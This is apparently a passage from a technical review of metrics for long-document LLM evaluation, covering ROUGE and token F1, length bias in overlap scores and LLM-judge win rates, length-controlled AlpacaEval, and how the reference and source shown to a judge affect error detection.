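| Score | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the reference answer | 0.93 | 0.58 |
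| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |

On average over the English tasks, people rated both outputs equally in about 56% of pairs, so a program that called every pair a tie would score about 0.56. By that standard, ROUGE-L's 0.90 on short answers is a strong result, and ROUGE-L takes almost no compute. On long answers, where BERTScore reached 0.54, none of the three scores does clearly better than that program, unless ties were much rarer on those tasks. The failure of word overlap on free text therefore doesn't show that a judge does well there.

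The reference for a free-text task was often only one sentence, yet a title can be worded acceptably in a great many ways. GPT-4 was probably too strict on such tasks because it relied on that one reference. It was too lenient on a task that asked models to reword a question as much as possible, often giving full marks when a model changed only "bring" to "take".

ROUGE can mislead even on short answers. In one task the possible labels were "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any wrong label shares two of its three words with the right one and scores about 0.67, so a model that always chose the wrong label could still average about 0.67. When Doostmohammadi and colleagues repeated the tests in Swedish, ROUGE-L's agreement with people fell by about 0.07. The models sometimes answered with a synonym of the required label, such as "sannolikt" (probable) for "troligt" (likely).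 If the set of answers is fixed, exact match after some normalisation is usually safer than ROUGE.

### Long summaries: relevance without accuracy

The best evidence for ROUGE on long documents comes from Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*. They trained 12 summarisation models, all versions of BART or PEGASUS, on scientific papers and another 12 on GovReport. The source documents averaged more than 6,000 tokens. Three people then assessed 204 summaries from each collection, one by each of the 12 models for each of 17 documents.

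People judged the outputs on relevance and factual consistency. Relevance was the share of the reference summary's main ideas that the output contained. Factual consistency was the share of the output's sentences without any of seven kinds of error, such as a wrong name or a claim not in the source. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each automatic score and the human ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

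| Automatic score | Relevance, papers | Relevance, GovReport | Factual consistency, papers | Factual consistency, GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| BARTScore, trained on the same collection | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

ROUGE-1 was the best measure of relevance in both collections, but it had no statistically significant relationship with factual consistency, and the small correlations were negative. BARTScore did best on factual consistency. It is based on the probability that a summarisation model assigns to the output given the source document, and it doesn't use the reference.

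This inability to detect errors mattered in practice because, on average, 81% of the GovReport summaries and 35% of the scientific paper summaries contained at least one factual error. A high ROUGE score could indicate that a summary covered many of the expected topics, but not that its statements about them were true. The false bridge sentence, for example, has the right topic and date but the wrong decision.

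Two features of the design favour ROUGE. Koh and colleagues defined relevance by comparison with the reference, so a summary that chose other important ideas lost points with the human raters as well as on ROUGE. All 12 versions had also been trained on the same kind of reference and had the same length limit, so their summaries were probably similar in style. Koh and colleagues warn that ROUGE may do worse on more abstractive summaries. Even with these advantages, ROUGE-1 accounts for only 28% of the variation in relevance on GovReport (a correlation of 0.53) and about 8% on the papers (0.29). That is too little to judge reliably which of two summaries is better, though averages over many documents should be more reliable.

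### Overlap with the source

Word overlap can also help find made-up details when it compares the output with the source document. The overlap scores discussed so far use a reference answer instead. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied one-line hotel highlights that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. For each of 120 highlights, they recorded what share of about 20 people saw an unsupported or contradictory claim. The simplest measure they tried, the word overlap between highlight and description, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's verdicts.

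ROUGE-L's F1 version scored only 0.41, and its recall version 0.56. The best score, 0.67, came from a recent model trained to classify whether one text follows from another, while an older model of that kind scored 0.08. Word overlap works here because an invented detail usually introduces new words. One test item praised a Dubai hotel's views of the Hudson River, and neither "Hudson" nor "River" appeared in the description. But a highlight that denied something in the description could easily pass, because it could reuse the description's words.

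The method probably doesn't transfer to long documents. A hotel description is short, so a word's absence from it is informative. An 80,000-word novel contains most ordinary words somewhere, so a false summary can consist entirely of words from the book.

Schmidtová and colleagues also asked three LLMs to mark the errors in a larger set of highlights. GPT-4o marked far too many and o3-mini far too few. This is only a limited reason for caution about judges, because the human markings used for comparison were poor. Only 24% of the paid annotators passed the attention checks, and in a sample that the company's experts reviewed, slightly more than half of the marked passages contained no error.

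### One model under different conditions

In Banerjee and colleagues' test on scientific papers, most of the conflict between token F1 and GPT-5's grades disappears on the 38 answerable questions. Comparing the three conditions pairwise for each of the five models gives 15 pairs, and the two scores rank 14 of them the same way. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose F1 is slightly higher with retrieval than with the full text (0.461 to 0.446), while its grade from GPT-5 is higher with the full text (0.592 to 0.513).

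A larger test gives an even clearer result. It uses three open-weight models, 150 answerable questions and four conditions. In one condition, the program searches the paragraphs of about 280 papers.

| Model | Score | Full text of 11 papers | Retrieval from 11 papers, plain | Retrieval from 11 papers, with titles and abstracts | Retrieval from about 280 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Token F1 | 0.553 | 0.364 | 0.360 | 0.385 |
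| GLM-5.2 | Judge | 0.735 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.497 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Token F1 | 0.467 | 0.388 | 0.418 | 0.369 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Judge | 0.701 | 0.497 | 0.537 | 0.497 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Token F1 | 0.375 | 0.316 | 0.349 | 0.329 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Judge | 0.523 | 0.397 | 0.450 | 0.433 |

F1 and the judge rank 16 of the 18 pairs of conditions in the same order, and the other two pairs tie on the judge's score. Two such different methods would be unlikely to agree this often if F1 mostly measured wording, though this doesn't show that the judge agrees with people.

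Each of these comparisons involves one model, which presumably phrases its answers in much the same way whether it reads a whole paper or three paragraphs. Its phrasing therefore affects F1 about equally in every condition, and differences in F1 mostly reflect whether the model found the right information. An answer that leaves out a fact usually also leaves out the words that the reference answer uses to state it.

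### When overlap is informative

An overlap score is somewhat reliable when the answers are short, the outputs are similar in style, and the differences in content are large. Short factual answers leave little room for paraphrase, but they still need to be checked for cases where a wrong answer would share most of its words with the correct one, such as numbers with the same unit or labels built from the same phrase.

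Similar style is the easiest condition to overlook. It usually holds when comparing one model under several settings, or several models trained on the same references. It often fails for models from different developers, which most people want to compare. A small test can check for this: people pick out a few dozen correct answers from each model, to the same questions where possible, and compare their average overlap scores. If one model's correct answers score clearly lower, the overlap score penalises its style, and a larger test set will make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

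ROUGE detects large differences in content only if they change enough words. A refusal, or an answer about the wrong person, shares almost no important words with a short reference. A long summary can differ greatly from its reference and still share many common words and character names with it, which may be why GPT-4o gained so little on ROUGE-L when Yen and colleagues gave it most of each novel.

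## Answer length as a distortion of both scores

A correct answer can get a low overlap score simply because it is longer than the reference. Suppose the reference has 7 words and a 70-word answer contains all of them in the same order. Recall is 7/7, or 1, and precision is 7/70, or 0.1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18.

The other 63 words may be a helpful explanation, but F1 treats them like errors. LLM judges react to length too, though less predictably.

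### The arithmetic of overlap

An output can't match more words than the shorter of the two texts contains, so

highest possible F1 = 2 × shorter length / (output length + reference length).

| Output length, relative to the reference | Highest recall | Highest precision | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Five times | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
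| Ten times | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

This ceiling matters most when the reference is short, because one sentence of explanation can make the output five times as long. It also explains a result in *The Illusion of Progress*, where answers of more than 100 tokens fell below the 0.3 cut-off for ROUGE-L whether or not they were accurate. A 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words. The ceiling hardly matters for long summaries. A summary 150 words longer than a 553-word GovReport reference could still score 0.88, far above what real systems get.

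Recall alone has the opposite fault, since a model can raise its score by padding and extra words never lower it. Researchers switched to F1 partly to penalise long summaries, but F1 does this only beyond a certain length. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total words in both texts, so adding text raises it whenever the share of added words that match is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, the score rises if more than one in five added words match. Words like "the" and "of" can supply many of these matches as long as the reference still contains unmatched copies of them. In the 7-word example, every word in the reference is already matched, so any further word lowers the score.

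*How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) measured how length affects ROUGE scores for news summaries of 50 to 300 words. Recall kept rising with length, even for sentences picked at random from the article. F1 rose steeply at first and declined gradually after about 100 words. The 16 systems the paper then compared wrote 43 to 85 words on average, a range in which F1 was still rising. Over that range, summaries made of random sentences gained five points of ROUGE-1 F1.

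Longer answers can also contain more content. Krishna and colleagues cut their system's paragraph-length answers to a tenth of their length, and ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating the shortened answers until they were as long as the originals raised the score only to 18.2. In this test, most of the gain from length came from new text rather than repetition.

### Why longer answers often win with a judge

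A longer answer has room for more relevant facts, so a judge may have good reason to prefer it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and in the study's experiments length affected verdicts through it. Length distorts the score when a judge also gives credit for wrong or irrelevant information.

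An and colleagues expected LLM judges' preference for longer answers to be worse with long documents, because a judge that isn't given the document may reward invented details that make an answer look thorough.

People also favour longer texts. When Sun and colleagues raised the limit on a simple news summary from 50 to 110 words, its average rating for informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale. In a test of spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a 17.3% preference for longer responses among LLM judges and a 12.9% preference among people. If the aim is to predict what people prefer, only the difference between these figures counts against the judges.

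Yen and colleagues' claim-based grading can instead penalise length, much as F1 does. Suppose a summary scores 0.65 and the reference supports 7 of its 10 sentences. If the model adds 10 true sentences about events that the reference omits, precision falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and the score falls from 0.65 to 0.44.

### The length instruction and its effects

An and colleagues noticed in early tests that model outputs were much longer than the references, so they added length instructions, such as "We need a 50-word summary" for a 50-word reference. The table shows the effect on Claude-100k, with GPT-4 as the judge. "Extra words" is the average difference in length between output and reference.

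| Dataset | Questions | Extra words, before → after | Overlap score, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 104 | 135 → 1 | 9.84 → 57.76 (F1) | 56.19 → 51.00 |
| NarrativeQA | 182 | 127 → 0 | 10.39 → 19.09 (F1) | 68.96 → 57.77 |
| SPACE (hotel reviews) | 120 | 165 → 27 | 15.43 → 18.61 (ROUGE-L) | 45.65 → 61.40 |
| QMSum | 156 | 183 → 22 | 14.04 → 18.13 (ROUGE-L) | 58.77 → 58.89 |

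On Natural Questions, Claude's F1 rose almost sixfold with the length instruction. A large rise was expected, because an answer 135 words longer than a 7-word reference can't score above 0.09. Without the instruction, ChatGLM2-32k scored 31.45, more than three times Claude's score, with answers only three words too long. With it, Claude led by 57.76 to 37.94, so the original F1 ranking largely reflected how short the answers were.

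The judge's verdicts also changed. Claude's win rate fell by 11 points on NarrativeQA but rose by 16 on the hotel reviews, where Claude went from losing to the baseline to clearly beating it. This difference may be because a long answer to a question about a story can mention several possibilities, one of which is right, while a long summary of hotel reviews mostly adds details that the judge is instructed not to reward. The five-point fall on Natural Questions could be due to chance. On QMSum, the win rate barely moved, although the summaries became 161 words shorter.

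The effect also depended on the model. Llama2-13b-chat's win rate on NarrativeQA rose from 30.69 to 45.07 while Claude's fell, so Claude's lead shrank from 38 points to 13. Across four models and four datasets, the instruction raised the win rate in ten of the 16 cases, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. Without length control, win rates are therefore no more reliable than overlap scores, although overlap scores can change much more.

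These changes reflect more than the judge's bias, because a model given a word limit writes a different answer, which may be better or worse. In An and colleagues' study, human graders gave all seven models they assessed a higher average score with the length instruction. A win rate also depends on the baseline's answers, so researchers should report whether the baseline received the instruction too.

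The instruction brought the automatic rankings closer to human rankings, and tau for the GPT-4 judge reached 1. But the two scores still conflicted in some cases, such as over Claude and ChatGLM2-32k on QMSum.

### What the length instruction costs

Telling a model the reference answer's word count gives it a hint about what kind of answer is expected. A count of two words, for example, suggests that the question calls for a name and not an explanation. Real users can't give this hint, because they don't know the answer.

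With the instruction, scores also depend on how well models obey word limits. LongChat-7b-16k's answers to Natural Questions were still 37 words too long on average, and its QMSum summaries went from 40 words too long to 70. Since an answer 37 words longer than a 7-word reference can't have an F1 above about 27 out of 100, LongChat's 20.21 is a poor measure of how often it found the right answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. Keeping to a limit is a useful skill, but a different one from understanding a long document. Publishing the remaining difference in length, as An and colleagues do, lets readers see when scores may mix the two.

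Users may not want answers of the same length as the reference. Someone who asks why a court rejected a claim may need the reasoning as well as the outcome, and a test that allows only five words can't show which model explains that reasoning best. Sun and colleagues similarly object to penalising summaries for being longer or shorter than the reference, because this assumes the reference length is ideal.

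A milder version would give models the same word limits as the people who wrote the references, which would be possible for QMSum. The prompt would then indicate the kind of answer expected without giving the length of each reference.

### Truncation and normalised ROUGE

The simplest alternative is to cut every output to the same number of words, L, before scoring it. If the reference also has L words, then

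precision = recall = F1 = matches / L.

Truncating outputs was normal practice in news summarisation when evaluations set a target length. But it penalises a model that puts its conclusion last, and it can't lengthen an output that is too short. Truncation is also a poor choice before LLM judging. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges complete answers alongside versions cut to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of cases, so a judge scoring truncated outputs may be reacting to the cut.

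Sun and colleagues keep the full text and divide its score by what random sentences of the same length would get:

normalised score = system's F1 / F1 of random sentences with the same average length

Normalising ROUGE scores for length can reverse a ranking. One system that extracted sentences produced outputs averaging 82 words and scored 0.409 on ROUGE-1. A version that also compressed the sentences averaged 43 words and scored 0.362. After normalisation, the compressed version scored higher, at 1.47 against 1.38. The method corrects for matches that length alone would produce, but it doesn't give credit for paraphrase.

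### Estimating the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval compares chat models with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions, using a version of GPT-4 as judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

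model term = θ(model) − θ(baseline)

length term = φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) / s)

instruction term = (ψ(model) − ψ(baseline)) × γ

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large length differences. The instruction term accounts for a model being better at some tasks than others, and γ is the difficulty of each instruction.

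To estimate the win rate at equal length, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(model term + instruction term)

If the model and instruction terms are zero and φ is 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 68% chance of winning, because tanh(1) is 0.76 and logistic(0.76) is 0.68. Without the length term, its chance would be 50%.

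Dubois and colleagues tested the length adjustment by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Claude 2.1's adjusted win rate still rose from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the detailed one, so either the adjustment is incomplete or the detailed answers were actually better.

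The adjustment can erase a large gap between two models. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. At equal length, the estimated win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is promising, but the evidence for an improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

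Developers can also game a regression that corrects for length. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters and left the best ones unchanged. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to short answers and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Restricting the size of φ reduced the estimate to 12.2%.

A simpler method averages two win rates, one for questions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter:

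length-balanced win rate = (win rate when longer + win rate when shorter) / 2

This becomes unstable if one group is small, and the truncation trick raised it by 40.8 points.

LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, uses a similar regression on people's votes but divides the length difference by the combined length of the two answers. A 20-token difference becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may have more substance, for example because they explain their reasoning, and that the regression can't separate this effect from a preference for length itself.

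If one model's summaries of novels are always 300 words longer than the baseline's, there are no comparisons at equal length, so the estimate for equal length depends almost entirely on the assumed formula. Asking each model for summaries of several lengths would provide the missing data.

### Do current judges still favour length?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, even for the same models. Soumik used 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was meant to add no new facts. The preference score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers, for 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's.

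| Judge | Soumik: preference for the longer answer | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

None of the 21 correlations exceeded 0.011. But the MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, so a near-zero correlation doesn't show that a judge would ignore padding. Correlations this low are also surprising, because longer answers are often more complete and even a fair judge would favour them somewhat. Soumik's pairs test padding more directly, but there are only 50 of them. They give good evidence that the Llama and Gemini judges preferred longer answers, but little evidence that Claude preferred shorter ones.

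Changing the judge's prompt does not reliably remove length bias. None of the strategies Soumik compared, which included a detailed rubric and step-by-step reasoning, reduced the preference for length in all five judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told their judges to ignore length. When they padded the better of two correct answers, all five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, still showed a bias, but against the padded answer. This may partly be sound judgement, since the better answer's advantage was its clarity and padding can make an answer less clear.

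Longer answers still do better in some current tests. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and up to 3 places better in longer medical conversations. The study didn't add filler to otherwise identical answers, so some of this advantage may come from more complete advice.

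Length can also affect how often a judge is right. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted outputs by length and measured the accuracy of four judges. Accuracy generally fell as outputs grew longer on three of the six datasets, but on another, some judges were more accurate on longer outputs.

Because the results vary so much, researchers should test their chosen judge on their own task. They can take a few dozen answers, add filler to a copy of each, and count how often the judge prefers the padded copy to the original. They should also add relevant facts from the document to a second copy of each, because a judge that always prefers the shorter answer would pass the filler test but penalise useful detail.

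## What the judge is shown: reference answer, source document or both

A judge can distinguish a true extra detail from an invented one only if its prompt contains the evidence. Besides the question and the model's output, researchers can include the reference answer, the source document, or both.

### Four set-ups

| The judge sees | Errors it can detect | Errors it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
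| Output only | Incoherence, repetition, self-contradiction, conflicts with general knowledge | Fluent false statements about the document, missing points |
| Output and reference | Contradictions of the reference, omission of points the reference includes | Invented details on matters the reference doesn't mention, mistakes the reference shares |
| Output and document | Invented details and contradictions of the document | Missing points, unless the judge works out for itself what was important |
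| Output, reference and document | In principle, all of these | In practice, this depends on which text the judge relies on |

Many long-document tests show the judge the reference answer but not the source document. An and colleagues do this when computing win rates, and HELMET does it in its claim-based grading.

A judge without the source document can't tell whether a detail missing from the reference is true or invented. In the bridge example, the reference is "the council approved the bridge in march", and a model's answer adds "by nine votes to four". Two towns could have this same reference and answer, with minutes that record a vote of nine to four in one town and eleven to two in the other. The judge receives the same prompt for both, so however capable it is and whatever its instructions, it must either let the invented vote pass or penalise the true one.

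A judge with the minutes can tell the two towns apart, but it may struggle with omissions, because it has to decide which facts belong in a summary. *LongSumEval* (2026) checks for omissions by having a language model try to answer questions about the document from the summary alone. Questions it can't answer point to gaps in the summary. To find false statements, the method generates questions from the summary's claims and compares the summary's answers with the document's. The score therefore depends on the choice of questions.

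A judge that sees only the output can miss errors that the source text would reveal. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked a system what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100–300 per square foot.

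### Fitting the document into the prompt

In 2023, many documents were too long for the judge's input. The longest that An and colleagues used had about 210,000 tokens.

Many source documents now fit in a judge's context window. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as judges, 17 of which accept 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words. That is enough for most government reports and meeting transcripts and for many novels, but not for the largest lawsuits in Multi-LexSum.

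Some recent tests still compare the output only with the reference. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) does this for questions about illustrated documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Many of the answers are a number or a short phrase. A reference may be enough for judging answers like these, but not for judging summaries.

### The same judge with different evidence

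Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, of the company Hosho, published the most direct comparison of the four set-ups in October 2026. They changed only the evidence in the prompt and kept the same judge throughout. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and so does flagging everything.

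They first tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 fact-checking datasets in which people have labelled whether a source supports each claim. The judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. Every judge with the source therefore scored well above every judge without it, even though the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

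Kumar and colleagues then tested how a reference affected Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. On FRANK, a collection of news summaries, the judge looked for errors in 632 sentences. On HaluEval QA, it assessed a correct and an invented answer to each of 500 questions. Every HaluEval set-up included the question, and the source was a short piece of background knowledge.

| The judge sees | FRANK: faulty sentences flagged | FRANK: correct sentences flagged | FRANK: balanced accuracy | HaluEval QA: balanced accuracy |
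|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Output and reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Output and source | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Output, reference and source | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On the news summaries, showing the judge the reference alone didn't help, and adding it to the article made the judgments worse. Without any evidence, the judge flagged nearly every faulty sentence, but only because it flagged most of the correct ones too. Showing it the article cut these false alarms from 80% to 31%, and adding the reference raised them again to 70%. A reference summary covers only part of an article, so a judge that relies on it will reject true sentences about the rest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this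 explanation.

On the questions with a single correct answer, the judge did better with the reference answer than with the source document. Part of this advantage is almost automatic, since the correct answers repeat the reference and the judge can accept them by matching words. The share of invented answers that the judge caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (0.882) than with the source (0.850).

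Repeat runs gave nearly the same results for the reference on both datasets, but they involved only one judge and one dataset of each kind. On FRANK, a small language model determined whether the errors the judge reported matched those people had marked, and nobody checked its output by hand. The gap between 0.769 and 0.618 is large enough to take seriously, but the result needs repeating with other judges and prompts.

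*EVA-Score* (2024) evaluates a summary without consulting the source document. It extracts facts from the summary and its reference, has a language model match them, and computes an F1 score. Its ranking of systems agreed perfectly with people's, with a Kendall's tau of 1, and on individual summaries its tau was 0.50, against 0.11 for ROUGE-1. This does not contradict the FRANK result, because the people had also extracted facts from both texts and computed F1 against the reference. The agreement shows that a program can imitate that comparison, which is a different task from finding false statements about the source. The published system-level values are also consistent with rankings of only four systems, so the perfect match is weak evidence.

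### How much of the source the judge needs

Kumar and colleagues also varied how much of the source the judge saw. They used 166 answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, in which people marked errors in answers based on retrieved passages. For each claim, they selected the three source sentences most similar to it. With only these sentences, which made up 11% of the source, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

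Whether the judge sees the right passages matters much more than how much other text it sees. In another RAGTruth test, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer when shown the source for a different question, compared with 12.4 when shown no source. It also found more of the marked errors, apparently because it flagged more overall. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by at most five points.

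When the researchers numbered the source sentences in the prompt and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and recall fell by only half a point.

All these sources were short: news articles, a few retrieved passages or a few sentences of background. Selecting 11% of such a text is easy, but 11% of an 80,000-word novel is 8,800 words, and the program has to find the right ones. The source also helped little on what Kumar and colleagues call long-document summarisation, where it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. This appears to be HaluEval's summarisation set, which consists of news articles far shorter than the documents in HELMET. Asking the judge to restate the source before its verdict made it less accurate.

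### Judges that receive the source

ContextualJudgeBench, a test set by Xu, Bansal and colleagues, contains 2,000 pairs of responses. The judge sees the source and must choose the better response in each pair. It is told to consider, in order, whether a refusal to answer is justified, faithfulness to the source, completeness and conciseness. Each pair appears in both orders, and the judge must be right both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

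The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%, and GPT-4o scored 45.8%. When the pairs differed in faithfulness, o1 was right on 84.4% of the question-answering pairs but only 59.2% of the summary pairs. The sources averaged about 400 tokens for the questions and 1,750 for the summaries, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to check claims against a source, scored 70.4% on the same summary pairs. Comparing this score with o1's overstates MiniCheck's relative performance, because MiniCheck scores each response separately, so the order can't affect it and guessing would give about 50%. Even so, a small specialised checker appears to be a serious alternative to a large general model for this task.

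Judges sometimes make the correct choice for the wrong reason. GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and checked whether they had used the right criterion. Counting a choice as correct only when they had lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The benchmark is also easier in one respect because its sources are short, averaging about 1,000 tokens, with the longest at nearly 10,000.

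Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, used longer texts. They combined eight datasets in which people had checked summaries for faithfulness. The average source length ranged from about 770 words to 7,600 across the datasets. GPT-4o checked each summary sentence against either the full source or one part at a time, such as a section or a news article. When it checked one part at a time, the researchers had to combine the verdicts.

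| How GPT-4o sees the source | Balanced accuracy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All at once | 64.1 |
| Part by part, highest score counts | 63.3 |
| Part by part, average score | 59.9 |
| Part by part, lowest score counts | 57.8 |

Taking the highest score makes sense because a true sentence about one section usually has no support in the others. But the best result is only 14 points above chance, on texts that fit easily into GPT-4o's input.

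The order of the parts also mattered. Wan and colleagues moved the parts most relevant to the summary to the beginning, middle or end. On a set of news collections whose articles had no natural order, balanced accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points. That set has only 90 summaries, so chance may account for some of the change, but average shifts across five datasets were still 3 to 4 points. The researchers recommend checking each part separately and keeping the highest score, which avoids the problem with almost no loss of accuracy. However, a sentence may combine facts from two parts, so that neither fully supports it.

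### Why newer summaries are harder to check

*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compares 11 automatic checkers on four collections of long-document summaries. One collection, UniSumEval, covers reports, medical papers, stories, interviews and meetings, and includes summaries from three generations of models. The table shows the correlation between each checker's scores and the share of summary sentences that people found consistent with the source.

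| Checker | Summaries by older models | By open LLMs | By proprietary LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore, an older checker | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The proprietary models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, and the checkers barely distinguished their better summaries from their worse ones. The drop in correlation is probably partly statistical. If nearly every summary is almost free of errors, human scores vary little and even a good checker will correlate less with them. But anyone comparing strong models faces the same difficulty, because the differences that matter are small.

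False alarms are a large part of the problem. People found errors in 392 of UniSumEval's 5,299 sentences, but the three checkers that Zhong and Litman examined closely each flagged between 904 and 1,179. Roughly three quarters or more of the flagged sentences were consistent with the source. If a checker flags one model's style more often than another's, these false alarms could easily outweigh a real difference in accuracy.

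Catching some of the errors that the checkers missed required understanding the story. According to one summary of a science fiction story, the crew had paid for their ship with their lives, but in the story greed led them to board a cursed derelict. All the checkers accepted the sentence. Another summary called the hero a space pirate, although he hunts pirates, and most of the checkers missed that too. The names and events in these sentences occur in the stories, and only the relations between them are wrong.

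### Checking claims against retrieved passages

Between showing the judge the whole document and showing it none, researchers can retrieve a few relevant passages for each claim. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, developed such a method because existing factuality checkers couldn't take long inputs. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a version with these steps:

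1. Split the summary into sentences.
2. Convert each summary sentence and each source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each summary sentence, find the K source sentences with the most similar vectors.
4. Add w neighbouring sentences on either side of each one, which gives K passages.
5. Score the summary sentence against each passage and keep the highest score.
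6. Average these scores over the whole summary.

In symbols,

score(sentence) = highest value of M(sentence, passage k), for k = 1 to K,

where M is any checker that compares a sentence with a short text.

The number of neighbouring sentences can change the score considerably. For the same summaries of European human rights judgments, AlignScore's average was 0.36 with no neighbours, 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, but scores from studies with different settings aren't comparable.

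They also measured how broad each claim was by its average similarity to all the sentences in the source. Broader claims got lower scores for the judgments and, less strongly, for science fiction stories. A specific claim may depend on one sentence, while the evidence for a broad one is scattered through the text. On a collection of computer science papers, several checkers gave broad claims higher scores, possibly because different papers repeated the same point.

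In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used human labels to test retrieval on whole books. They hired people who had already read recent novels to check 3,158 claims from LLM-written summaries of 26 books, which averaged 121,000 tokens. For seven of the books, they asked language models to verify 723 claims, 69 of which the readers had marked unfaithful. The models saw either no evidence, passages the readers had quoted, five retrieved passages of up to 256 tokens each, or the entire book.

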